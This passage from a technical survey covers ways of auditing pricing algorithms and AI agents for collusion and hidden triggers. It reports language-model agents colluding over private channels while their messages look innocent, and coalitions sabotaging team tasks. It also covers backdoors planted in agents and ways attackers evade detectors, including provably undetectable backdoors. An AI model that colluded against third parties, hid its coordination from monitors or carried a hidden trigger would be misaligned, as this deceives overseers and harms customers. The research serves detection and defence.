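Under the 2024 audit, a seller has to give every price some probability in every round, which would exclude a shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 refinement removes this requirement. The auditor instead makes the least favourable assumption about prices the seller never uses. Since a higher price should not increase sales, the auditor assumes an unused price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller used. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales. The pessimistic regret is the highest regret consistent with the data, and the auditor again takes its lowest value over the range of possible costs.

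The assumption does the shop little harm, because charging 3.00 could have added at most 0.01 per unit sold. But a seller that always charges 0.50 would still fail, even if that is the best price, because the auditor has to assume that 0.95 would have sold as many units. Sellers can leave small gaps between the prices they try, but they still have to try some well above and below their usual ones. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can avoid this problem if it must reliably fail every seller whose regret doesn't vanish, since sales at the untried prices might have been as high as the auditor assumes.

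The refinement also lets an auditor work without the seller's logged probabilities if the seller's algorithm changes them slowly, because the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears in a stretch of rounds. The researchers leave open how to check from the data that an algorithm changes its probabilities slowly.

Neither version of the audit evaluates the seller's whole policy. Hartline and colleagues consider a seller that secretly flips a coin before the first round to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. If the competitive one runs, they would not flag the seller, even if the auditor had evidence of the coin flip. They also prove that no audit of the record could consistently estimate the regret of the coin-flipping algorithm as a whole, however much the seller experiments. An agent with a hidden trigger can therefore pass if the trigger has not occurred.

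### High prices that resemble high costs

To find out how much an unknown cost matters, Hartline and colleagues simulated the same two sellers, with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and 19 possible prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Both sellers used Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Their version kept no record of the rival's prices and chose a price at random in 1% of rounds. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, for a million rounds each time.

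The sellers usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable correlated equilibrium. Their profits rose from 0.159 and 0.114 a round to 0.169 and 0.122. The estimated regret was about 0.012 at seller 1's true cost of 0.1, and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the auditor would flag seller 1 if it knew the true cost, but would pass it if the range of possible costs extended to 0.3.

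The result follows from the demand in this market, which makes 0.60 the best available reply to a rival's price of 0.65 for a seller with any unit cost between about 0.21 and 0.31. A record of colluding low-cost sellers can therefore look like a record of honest sellers with higher costs, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate the market to narrow the range of possible costs, or require companies that supply pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

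The comparison with 0.006 also leaves out the error margin. If the random choices were spread evenly over the 19 prices and α is 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds. No seller in this market can earn as much as 1 a round, so the complete test would fail every seller. The margin would fall to 0.006 only after about 600 trillion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and the estimates may be useful much sooner, but the experiment does not show that the complete test works with a realistic amount of data. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

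### Threats and the need to audit every seller

Policies A and B both have a regret of 2 a round against an always-High rival, so the audit flags both. But the audit can't show whether a threat keeps the price up because, like the e-value test, it holds the rival's actions fixed. If the rival did play Low, B would punish it by playing Low too, and B's regret would be zero in every round of punishment because Low is the better reply to either price. B would therefore look competitive during the punishment, although it looks collusive when the rival plays High.

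Because the calculation holds B's actions fixed, a seller facing B has a regret of 2 for each round of joint High, as if it could have undercut B every time without a response. B's punishment would soon have cost the seller more than it gained. Policy regret takes such reactions into account, and a patient seller facing B would have no policy regret. Hartline and colleagues reject this measure for their audit because they regard high prices that depend on such reactions as collusion. The audit therefore treats a seller that keeps its price high to avoid punishment in the same way as one that fails to find a more profitable price. They accept that the audit will also fail some sellers whose algorithms are merely bad, and argue that good algorithms are easy to obtain.

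Many economists consider retaliation the mark of collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) disputes this by showing that high prices can arise when neither seller threatens the other. In its model, one seller uses a learning algorithm whose regret vanishes. A second seller then chooses a fixed distribution of prices, so it never responds to the first seller.

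For example, suppose customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1, and production costs nothing. Competition would push the price close to zero. The second seller instead draws its price at random between 0.37 and 1, so that the chance of a price of p or more is 0.37/p. The learning seller then earns about 0.37 a round at any price in that range, because its chance of a sale falls in proportion as its price rises. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learning seller's best choice. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence that prices can reach at least this share of the monopoly price, although the share they prove is smaller.

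The learning seller passes the audit because its price is a best reply. The second seller could have earned nearly 1 a round by slightly undercutting the learning seller, so its regret is about 0.63. Hartline and colleagues therefore answer that their audit would catch the second seller, and that high prices cannot persist in this way when both sellers' calibrated regret vanishes. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) still bases the case for regulation on calibrated regret, because a rival can gain no more from an algorithm whose calibrated regret vanishes than by committing to a fixed strategy in advance. But the second seller's price distribution is such a strategy, so a regulator has to audit every seller, including those that set prices by hand.

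### Regret in teams of language models

Regret depends on whose objective the auditor uses. Joint High gives each seller an individual regret of 2, yet no other pair of prices would earn the two sellers more in total. If the auditor's objective were their combined profit, the regret for the same record would be zero.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, audit teams of language-model agents against the objective their operator gave them. Each agent makes some of the decisions in a task, and a known formula scores the combined result, so the auditor can calculate what other choices would have scored. In one task, hospital departments schedule patients while a provisioner agent distributes supplies. In another, agents divide up software jobs according to skill, urgency and workload, with a penalty when two choose the same job. In the third, agents schedule meetings.

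The team's regret is the difference between the best possible score and the score it achieved. Each agent's individual regret is calculated using its share of the credit for the score. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the suspected colluders. Separately, the language model GPT-5.4 reads the agents' messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

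In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models. In one condition the two agents had ordinary instructions, and in the other they had instructions to maximise their own joint reward.

| Change compared with no private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
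|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, even without instructions to do so. Their statistical tests support this for messages but not for actions. Under ordinary instructions, the message score rose by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19. It rose in 11 of the 19 models, and at least that many would show a rise about a third of the time if the channel had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall. The researchers then ran one model, GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times and found a significant rise in its coalition advantage. They had chosen it because it showed a large rise in the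 first experiment, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Agents' messages also didn't always match their actions within the experiments. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but chose actions that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents running Kimi-K2-Instruct gained little even when they acted first and better options were available. In other cases, agents' actions favoured the pair but their messages looked innocent. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in coalition advantage and the change in message score was weak and not statistically significant in either condition.

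The message scores are uncertain. Three people rated 36 transcripts using the same three sets of instructions as the language model. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the median human rating was 0.67 for the simplest instructions, but only 0.37 and 0.42 for the other two. Reading messages can still help when agents coordinate in words. In 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, a monitor that read the private channel and reported coordination to the whole team reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4.

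In the hospital task, overall regret and coalition advantage were suited to detecting different kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers told a coalition that included the provisioner to favour itself without harming the team's result, normalised overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team, between 0.04 and 0.09. The coalition advantage was usually positive, so the auditor could detect a shift in rewards that did not show in the team's total. When the coalition instead sabotaged the team at a loss to itself, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalition advantage is unreliable for detecting this kind of sabotage because the saboteurs also lose reward.

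The auditor must know which agents to suspect before it can calculate the coalition advantage, and Nakamura and colleagues assume that it does. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs. An auditor that checked them all would sometimes find a large advantage by chance, so it would need a stricter threshold, which would make real collusion harder to detect.

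## Forcing a deviation to see how the policy responds

A seller's regret shows what it gave up by keeping its price high, but not whether the threat of retaliation made this worthwhile. An observer who can play against the seller, or change the prices it sees, can find out by undercutting it once and watching what it charges next. This method treats collusion as a conditional plan, in which each seller keeps its price high as long as the other does and retaliates otherwise. A record of steady high prices contains no undercutting that could trigger retaliation, so the observer has to introduce it.

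Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) makes the legal case for this view. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a price above the competitive level and punish it for departing from that price. High prices alone don't qualify, since a government price floor would also produce them. US courts require evidence of an agreement, so on Harrington's reading, firms whose programs learn to collude by themselves break no law. But a program's pricing rule, unlike a manager's thoughts, is in principle open to inspection, so he proposes banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, whatever their owners intended.

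He describes two ways to test for such a property. One is to read the program, which can work if the policy is stored as a table but reveals little if it is a neural network. The other is to feed the program different market conditions and record its prices. Nobody can try every input, but an observer interested in retaliation can vary only the rivals' past prices and repeat the comparison for a representative sample of costs and demand conditions. However, a program that keeps learning may no longer use the policy that set last year's prices, and it may also detect that it is being tested.

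Harrington would choose the banned properties by experiment. Researchers would run learning algorithms in simulated markets, look for properties that accompany high prices but not competitive ones, then repeat the simulations with those properties forbidden. He would judge each property by a likelihood ratio. If 80% of collusive algorithms and 5% of competitive ones had a property, its ratio would be 16.

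### A forced price cut

Later forced-deviation tests derive from an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Earlier simulations had mostly reported the prices that learning sellers reached, and Calvano and colleagues wanted to know what kept those prices high.

Two simulated sellers of slightly different products each used Q-learning to choose among 15 possible prices. Each seller based its choice on both prices from the previous round, so its table of estimated values covered 225 possible situations. It chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. Profit in the next round counted for 95% as much as profit in the current one. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.93.

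The researchers treated a run as finished when neither policy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took from about 400,000 to several million rounds. They ran 1,000 simulations at each setting of the learning parameters. Depending on the setting, the sellers gained on average 70% to 90% of the extra profit full collusion would have brought.

Two control experiments suggested that the sellers' ability to punish mattered. Sellers with no memory, which could not respond to a price cut, made only modest extra profits. When sellers valued the next round's profit at 35% of the current round's, the extra profit fell to 16% of the maximum. Most of that could have come from the price list, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would produce about 12%.

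Once the policies had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its own price in response, and both prices then climbed back to their earlier level, typically within five to seven rounds. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation, although nobody had told them to collude and they could communicate only through prices.

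Sometimes the punishment occurs without an observer forcing a deviation. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues report that price wars between Q-learning sellers followed both real deviations and chance falls in demand. A long record from such a market would contain examples of the punishment, but the observer would still have to work out what triggered each one.

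### Whether the response deters undercutting

A fall in price after a forced cut is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object in *Artificial Collusion* that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern.

Suppose two sellers in the High/Low game both play High if they charged the same price in the previous round and Low if they didn't, a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. If an observer forces one of them to play Low once, both play Low in the next round and return to High in the round after that. The forced seller earns 5 and then 1, the same total of 6 as it would have earned from joint High, but it receives more of the money early. A seller that values later profit even slightly less than current profit would therefore gain by undercutting, so this response can't be what keeps the price up, even though it looks like punishment followed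 by forgiveness.

The same response does deter undercutting in Calvano and colleagues' market if the sellers can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price. Under den Boer and colleagues' payoffs, a seller gains about 0.03 by undercutting for one round and loses about 0.11 in the round of punishment. An observer therefore has to plot the prices and also compare the gain from the cut with the loss that follows.

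When den Boer and colleagues ran this two-price version 1,000 times, both sellers ended up with win-stay-lose-shift in 41% of runs and with a grim trigger in 2.4%. In about 53%, they settled on pairs of policies that were not an equilibrium, some of which may still have produced high prices. The result also depended on slow learning. When the sellers stopped experimenting a hundred times sooner, the share that ended with either punishing strategy fell from 46% to 1%. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that this type of algorithm gives no reason for alarm, though they expect someone could build a better one that does learn to collude.

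Their criticism bears more on how often Q-learning leads to collusion than on the value of forcing a deviation. Calvano and colleagues checked whether the settled policies were best replies to each other. At one typical setting, they were in about half the runs, counting only the situations that normal play reached. But the policies were very rarely best replies in every situation that followed a deviation. Some of the responses may therefore result from poor learning in situations the sellers seldom visited. Forcing a price rise as well would be a useful control. If a seller responds to a rise and a cut with the same drop in price, it is probably not punishing undercutting.

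Language-model agents have also reached anticompetitive outcomes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024. Fish and colleagues found price fixing, and Lin and colleagues found agents dividing markets between them. Harrington's definition would also require evidence of a reward and punishment rule. A forced deviation is easy to stage with a language model because it usually receives the history as text. The observer can change one past price, leave the rest of the text alone and compare the model's next prices with and without the change over many runs.

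### Measuring the response to defection

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, turn the forced price cut into a measurement with a theoretical guarantee. They build on simple penal codes, which the economist Dilip Abreu described in 1988. A simple penal code consists of an initial path of play and a punishment path for each player. If one player alone deviates from the current path, everyone switches to the path that punishes that player. The code is stable only if, at every point, a player's gain from deviating is no greater than its loss from the resulting punishment. This includes points during a punishment, so that it is in the punishers' interest to carry it out.

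Two sellers that both follow policy B use such a code if they care enough about later rounds. On the initial path, both play High. The punishment path for either seller is that both play Low forever.

Sivachandran and Paleja measure the total variation distance between a seller's action probabilities after its rival cooperates and after its rival defects. The distance is 0 for policy A, which plays High in both cases, and 1 for policy B, which switches from High to Low. Policy C's plan doesn't depend on the rival, so its distance is 0 unless the observer happens to include the rare signal.

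They prove that if a policy enforces cooperation through a simple penal code, this distance is at least

ε = (1 − δ) × Δ / (r_max − r_min),

where δ is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this round's, Δ is the deviator's total loss from the punishment, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible payoffs in a round. The proof has four steps:

1. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round, so at some point a player could gain by deviating. To deter it, the punishment must impose a loss, Δ.
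2. Suppose the deviator goes back to cooperating at once while the other player punishes it. It can't do better this way than with its best response to the punishment, so it still loses at least Δ.
3. The only difference from undisturbed cooperation is now the other player's choice of actions, which must therefore account for the whole loss.
4. A given distance between two sets of action probabilities can change the expected payoff in a round by at most that distance times the range of payoffs. Adding up all later rounds, with their declining weights, gives the bound.

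B's punishment lowers the rival's payoff from 3 to 1 in every later round, so Δ is 2/(1 − δ). With payoffs from 0 to 5, the bound is 0.4, well below the actual distance of 1. The bound is much weaker for short punishments. If two sellers punish with two rounds of joint Low and δ is 0.95, Δ is 3.9 and the bound is only 0.039. An observer may need many trials to detect a gap that small in a policy that randomises. If the seller chooses each price about half the time, the observer needs roughly 3,000 trials after cooperation and another 3,000 after defection for the gap to reach three standard errors.

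The proof covers two players with a finite number of actions. It assumes that cooperation involves no randomness, that the policy under test has stopped changing, and that the observer knows the policy's exact action probabilities. The observer must also sort the rival's actions correctly into cooperation and defection. If a share α of the actions in each group is misclassified, the guaranteed distance falls by 2α, so an error rate of 2% would eliminate the bound of 0.039. Sivachandran and Paleja also assume, based on Calvano and colleagues' results, that Q-learning sellers use simple penal codes.

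The measurement can understate a lasting response to a deviation, because it sorts rounds only by the rival's previous action. Suppose B's rival plays Low in round 51 of a 1,000-round game and High in all the others. B plays Low from round 52 onwards, almost always just after the rival has played High, so the measured distance is only about 0.05. An observer can avoid this by restarting B before each trial.

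### Training agents not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja also use the distance during training. Their method, CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection), subtracts λ times the distance from each seller's reward, where λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if

λ > (r_max − r_min) / (ε − 2α),

training cannot settle on a simple penal code that contains a real punishment. For B the threshold is 5/0.4 = 12.5, a penalty two and a half times the highest payoff in the game.

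Removing retaliation doesn't guarantee competition, because two sellers could both learn to charge the monopoly price whatever the other does. CURB therefore also adds to the training data invented experiences in which a seller undercuts its rival, earns the extra profit and suffers no retaliation. Sivachandran and Paleja have no proof that this second part works, so they tested the two parts together in simulations.

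In Calvano and colleagues' market, sellers without CURB gained 88% of the extra profit available from collusion. With λ at 0.2, CURB reduced this to 0.3%, averaged over 20 runs of three million rounds. At that setting, CURB's penalty alone reduced collusion only partially, and its invented experiences alone hardly changed it. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the extra profit close to zero. The same value eliminated it in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. CURB also reduced collusion substantially when the researchers replaced the sellers' tables with neural networks, but they tested this only in the pricing market.

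These penalties were smaller than the theorem requires. The researchers divided all profits by the monopoly profit, and on that scale the payoffs in den Boer and colleagues' analysis span at least 0.74. The threshold for λ is at least as large as this span, but the largest λ in the experiments was 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these experiments, though their results are evidence that the method works in the simulations.

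Sivachandran and Paleja then forced one trained seller to cut its price in round 50. Without treatment, the other seller cut its price too, and both prices recovered within a few rounds. After training with only the penalty (λ = 0.5), the other seller did not react. This confirms that the penalty removed the retaliation, but not that prices were competitive, because two sellers following policy A would pass the same check.

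### Harmless reasons to respond

Honest sellers also respond to their rivals. In the High/Low game, Low is the more profitable reply to either price, so a competitive seller has no reason to react to its rival's last move. But when the sellers' products differ, the best reply to a lower price is often a slightly lower price. A seller that expects its rival to repeat a price cut will then lower its own price, without meaning it as a threat. It may also take the rival's cut as a sign that demand has fallen.

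The total variation distance is a poor measure here because it ignores the size of the response. If a seller always charges 1.60 after one rival price and 1.59 after a lower one, the two price distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, the same as for B. The lower bound doesn't help, because it is the minimum distance for a policy with a threat, and a policy without one can have a distance just as large.

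Harrington accepts that a practical ban could not cover every algorithm that takes rivals' prices into account. He expects that pricing software can keep its useful functions, such as estimating demand and adjusting quickly to market conditions, without trying to influence what rivals charge later. He offers this as a first impression that needs rigorous study, and concedes that his approach would fail if the same properties served both purposes.

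Sivachandran and Paleja reply that a designer can choose which actions count as defection, and so penalise only coordination that harms others. Their experiments used a simpler rule that counted any price below the recent median as a defection. They also ignored responses that moved in the wrong direction to be a punishment, but an honest seller that follows a price cut lowers its price, just as a retaliating seller does.

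Combining the forced deviation with a regret audit would separate these cases better than either does alone. The honest follower has little regret because it charges the best reply to its rival's price. A has regret but does not respond to the deviation. B has regret and does respond, and the rival loses more profit from that response than it gains by undercutting. Regret together with a response this large is good evidence of a threat that supports high prices, provided that the estimates of costs and demand are sound.

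Outside markets, an operator may want agents to reciprocate. Delivery robots that give way to each other, but stop giving way to a robot that never does the same, also follow a rule of reward and punishment. Sivachandran and Paleja call a penal code collusive only if it leaves some third party worse off than one-round equilibrium play would. Forcing a deviation can't show whether anyone is harmed in this way, so the observer has to assess that separately.

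### High prices without a threat

Both Harrington and Calvano et al. say that competing sellers keep prices high mainly by threatening each other or by failing to find the most profitable price. Calvano et al. add that firms would soon drop pricing software that performed badly, so only the threats should worry regulators.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that this leaves out a third possibility, a learning seller paired with a second seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution. If the learning seller's calibrated regret vanishes, some such distribution yields near-monopoly prices and gives neither seller a reason to change its algorithm. The second seller could profit from undercutting for a while, but the learning seller would gradually lower its own price and erase the gain.

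A one-round forced deviation would miss this arrangement. The second seller's prices don't depend on history, so its distance is exactly 0. The learning seller's distance would usually be small, since a typical algorithm of this kind changes its probabilities only slightly after one round. If the observer kept undercutting for thousands of rounds, the learning seller would eventually cut its price, but only because the lower price had become more profitable. Whether this counts as a threat is debatable, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues say that neither strategy explicitly encodes one.

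Algorithms can also reach high prices in simpler ways. Hansen and colleagues (2021) showed that two identical algorithms without randomness always change their prices together, so neither discovers the benefit of undercutting the other. Abada and colleagues (2024) found that algorithms with too little memory to retaliate against a price cut can still reach high prices if they don't explore enough. The argument that firms would drop poorly performing software may apply to these cases, but not when neither seller could gain by switching algorithms.

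It is unknown how often such arrangements arise in practice. The model assumes a fixed total demand and no production costs, and one seller must commit to a suitable price distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers in the model's simplest market use common learning algorithms that favour whichever price has earned most so far. Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether their measurement would be informative about collusion that doesn't rely on punishment. Under Harrington's definition, high prices without a reward and punishment scheme are not collusion. A regulator concerned with what customers pay would still want to detect them, and a regret audit of both sellers is better suited to that than a forced price cut.

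## Searching a policy for hidden triggers

Undercutting a seller once can expose a threat like policy B's, because the observer knows which move should provoke it. This doesn't help with policy C, which is triggered by an order code the observer doesn't know.

In a shared environment, the trigger can also be another agent's behaviour. Security researchers call a trigger planted in a model a backdoor. In 2021, Wang and colleagues demonstrated BackdooRL, a backdoor attack on agents that compete in simulated physical games. The victim plays well until its opponent makes a particular series of movements, then fails as fast as it can.

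There are too many such sequences to try them all. A humanoid in these games sets 17 numbers at each step, so a 25-step trigger consists of 425 numbers. Even if each number had only two possible values, there would be about 10¹²⁸ sequences of that length. The observer also doesn't know how long the trigger is.

### Training an opponent to provoke failure

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for triggers by using reinforcement learning to train a second policy solely to make the suspected agent fail. The observer must be able to run the suspected agent in its environment and see its rewards, but doesn't need its weights.

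A useful clue makes the search feasible. Once triggered, the agents in these experiments keep doing badly for many steps, even if the opponent then stands still or moves at random. The observer therefore doesn't have to recognise the trigger, only its effect on the agent's total reward, which becomes clear after about 40 steps. The search works as follows:

1. The observer freezes the suspected agent's policy and lets the search policy play against it for a few steps (10 in the humanoid games and 40 in a game between four-legged "ants"). At each step, the search policy earns the negative of the suspected agent's reward.
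2. The search policy then stops acting for 50 steps while the observer adds up the suspected agent's reward.
3. If the suspected agent has failed, the search policy receives a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise it receives a penalty of 1,000.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the search policy towards actions that earned more, and the cycle repeats for up to about 2,500 iterations.
5. The observer repeats the whole search from other random starting conditions, known as seeds, because a backdoor may respond in some situations and not in others. A single successful search is enough to judge the agent compromised.

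A humanoid fails by falling over. Ants don't fall so clearly, so for them the observer needs a threshold. Guo and colleagues run the suspected agent 500 times against an inactive opponent and record its loss each time, meaning the negative of its total reward. The threshold is

T = median loss + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the losses from their own median. For a bell curve, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation, so the threshold is four standard deviations above the typical loss.

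To remove the backdoor, the observer takes the episodes in which the agent failed and looks for replacement actions that would have earned the agent the most reward from that point on. The observer then retrains the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected episodes and ordinary ones. Unlike the search for triggers, this retraining changes the agent's weights.

### Detection rates and failures

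Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents in each of four games. Two ants race to opposite finish lines in one game, and two humanoids do the same in another. In the third, one humanoid tries to stop another from crossing a line, and in the fourth, two humanoids try to knock each other over in a ring. With enough seeds, the method correctly classified every agent.

Single searches were less reliable. The lowest success rates within 2,000 iterations were 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. If searches succeed independently, an observer facing the 11.6% rate would need 25 seeds for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. In another test, searching with one seed exposed about 80% of the backdoored agents in three of the games, and searching with three seeds exposed all of them. The lower rates probably come from variants of the attack in which the triggered agent stands still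 or moves at random, since these agents lost less often and were harder to detect.

Repeated searches also give a benign agent more chances to fail. If each search had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 500 searches of each agent would wrongly flag about 39% of benign agents. Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms, but with 50 benign agents per game, the true rate in any one game could be as high as about 6%.

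The ring game is a weak test of the search. The backdoored humanoids there tended to fall in response to almost any unfamiliar movement, so even an untrained search policy could make them fall. Guo and colleagues also tried to include a ring game for ants but dropped it because the backdoored ants mostly stood still.

The search often finds sequences that differ from the attacker's trigger but still set off the agent. In the humanoid games, 10 steps were enough to set off agents whose planted trigger lasted 25. This imprecision makes triggers easier to detect. If only one exact sequence worked, nearly every attempt would earn the same penalty, and the search policy would have little to learn from until it found that sequence by luck.

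An attacker who knows about the method can also adapt. When Guo and colleagues trained backdoored agents to fail more slowly, those agents evaded detection in all four games. But the backdoor became less effective, and in three of the games the trigger made the agents lose only slightly more often. The researchers acknowledge that a better attack might avoid detection without weakening the backdoor.

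### Newer searches and their blind spots

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained search policy with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used in game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a possible action by the opponent. The method simulates what follows, scores the branch by how badly the suspected agent does, and makes more of its later attempts near the most damaging actions. It then replays promising sequences to confirm that they reliably cause the failure. The observer needs a simulator but not the agent's weights.

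The researchers compared their method with PolicyCleanse and with random actions, using 500 seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. They tested on the games and on a simulated mobile network whose controller had backdoors that responded to their triggers almost always, sometimes or rarely. The table shows the average share of seeds in which each method found a trigger.

| Backdoored agent | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
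|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Humanoid | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Network controller, almost always responds | 1% | 95% | 94% |
| Network controller, sometimes responds | 2% | 48% | 91% |
| Network controller, rarely responds | 2% | 12% | 74% |

For ants, PolicyCleanse did no better than random movement, which suggests that many different movements set off the backdoor. For humanoids, it did better than random movement, and it reached about 80% with 3,000 episodes in its original tests. Tree search was much better at finding backdoors that rarely responded, and it found no triggers in benign agents. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers because it can't explore every sequence.

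Their method can also protect an agent without retraining it. When the opponent's action resembles part of a known trigger, the method runs a short search for a safer reply. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 35% to 53%, compared with 40% after PolicyCleanse's retraining. For ants, retraining did better, with a win rate of 40% compared with 31%. The search takes about 2,000 simulated steps for each replaced action in these games, which may be too slow for some uses.

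Both searches normally look for low reward, so they can miss a backdoor that harms others while benefiting the agent. Policy C is an example, because playing Low earns it more in that round whatever the rival plays. A search policy rewarded with the negative of C's reward would learn to avoid the order code. Chen and colleagues point out that an observer can use another score instead, such as the number of Low prices. The observer must then know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but does not need to know what triggers it.

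Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give another reason not to rely on reward, namely that some newer attacks keep it looking normal while the backdoor is active. They instead monitor the probabilities the agent gives to its actions. At each step they calculate

D = ½ × Σ [(p − μ) / σ]²,

where p is the current probability of an action, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. The sum covers all available actions. Suppose a seller normally gives High a probability of 0.9 and Low 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, both are four standard deviations from normal and D is 16.

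In four Atari games, this approach had an AUROC above 0.90. Versions of it also worked for competing and cooperating agents. In one cooperative setting, an attack reduced the team's win rate from 99% to 22%, and replacing suspicious actions raised it to 97%. The method would still produce false alarms, since it sets its threshold so that about 5% of clean runs exceed it. *BehaviorGuard* is one of several recent methods that monitor an agent during use. Another, *PolicyGuard* (2026), also flags suspicious steps without access to the agent's weights or to complete episodes.

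Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor inevitably shifts the action probabilities a little even when the trigger is absent. To detect that shift, an observer needs a baseline from an agent known to be clean, because earlier runs of the suspected agent would contain the same shift. The researchers acknowledge this reliance and have not yet tested attackers who try to keep the shift small.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

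A better search might find a trigger that an earlier one missed, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical search can find some backdoors. They consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. A malicious company can plant a backdoor that the bank can't detect without a secret key. The company can use the key to change any application slightly and obtain the decision it wants.

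The proof has several versions, which differ in what the detector can see and in which mathematical problems must be hard.

| Access | Classifiers covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | Those from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| White-box: all weights and the training data | One-hidden-layer networks trained with random Fourier features | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard to solve |
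| White-box, as above | One-hidden-layer networks with random ReLU units | Finding certain weak patterns planted in random data is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. The random Fourier features method fixes the first layer of a network at random and trains only the output layer. ReLU units, a common building block of neural networks, output zero for any negative input.

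In the black-box version, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the white-box versions, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The malicious company can use the prescribed training procedure and data, because it tampers only with the random numbers.

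These theorems are about classifiers, but a policy that chooses High or Low after each history is a similar function. An attacker who controls enough of what the policy observes could probably use the same idea to plant a trigger that neither PolicyCleanse nor tree search could find in a reasonable time. The black-box theorem also contradicts the argument that every backdoor must change behaviour on ordinary inputs, so the drift that Yu and colleagues measured is a property of the attacks they tested rather than of all backdoors.

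*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims that a neural network can contain a backdoor that no detector could identify, even with unlimited computing power. According to the same paper, a 2024 method extends the white-box result to some language models but is too inefficient for practical use.

### What the theorems do not show about ordinary training

The theorems show that a skilled and malicious trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor, but not how often this happens or that ordinary training would ever produce one. A seller might learn to undercut after a certain order code because doing so increased its reward during training. It would have no secret key, and nobody would have designed its weights to resist inspection. Its trigger could still be hard to find, but only because it is rare or the network is complicated.

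The white-box proofs also cover only simple networks whose first layer stays random. Developers usually train all of a network's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these white-box backdoors would survive such training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only label training examples has less power. If training on inputs the attacker has marked as triggers or as normal produces a model that reacts correctly to new triggers, the training procedure has learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. A trigger too hard for the defender to learn this way would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to plant by training.

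In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko compared two triggers that each depended on a secret, one learnable and one cryptographically hard. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded with the learnable trigger, and both stayed at chance with the hard one. But the result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, so it doesn't help an observer who suspects policy C but has never seen its order code to find the first trigger.

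### Checking a suspicious input when it arrives

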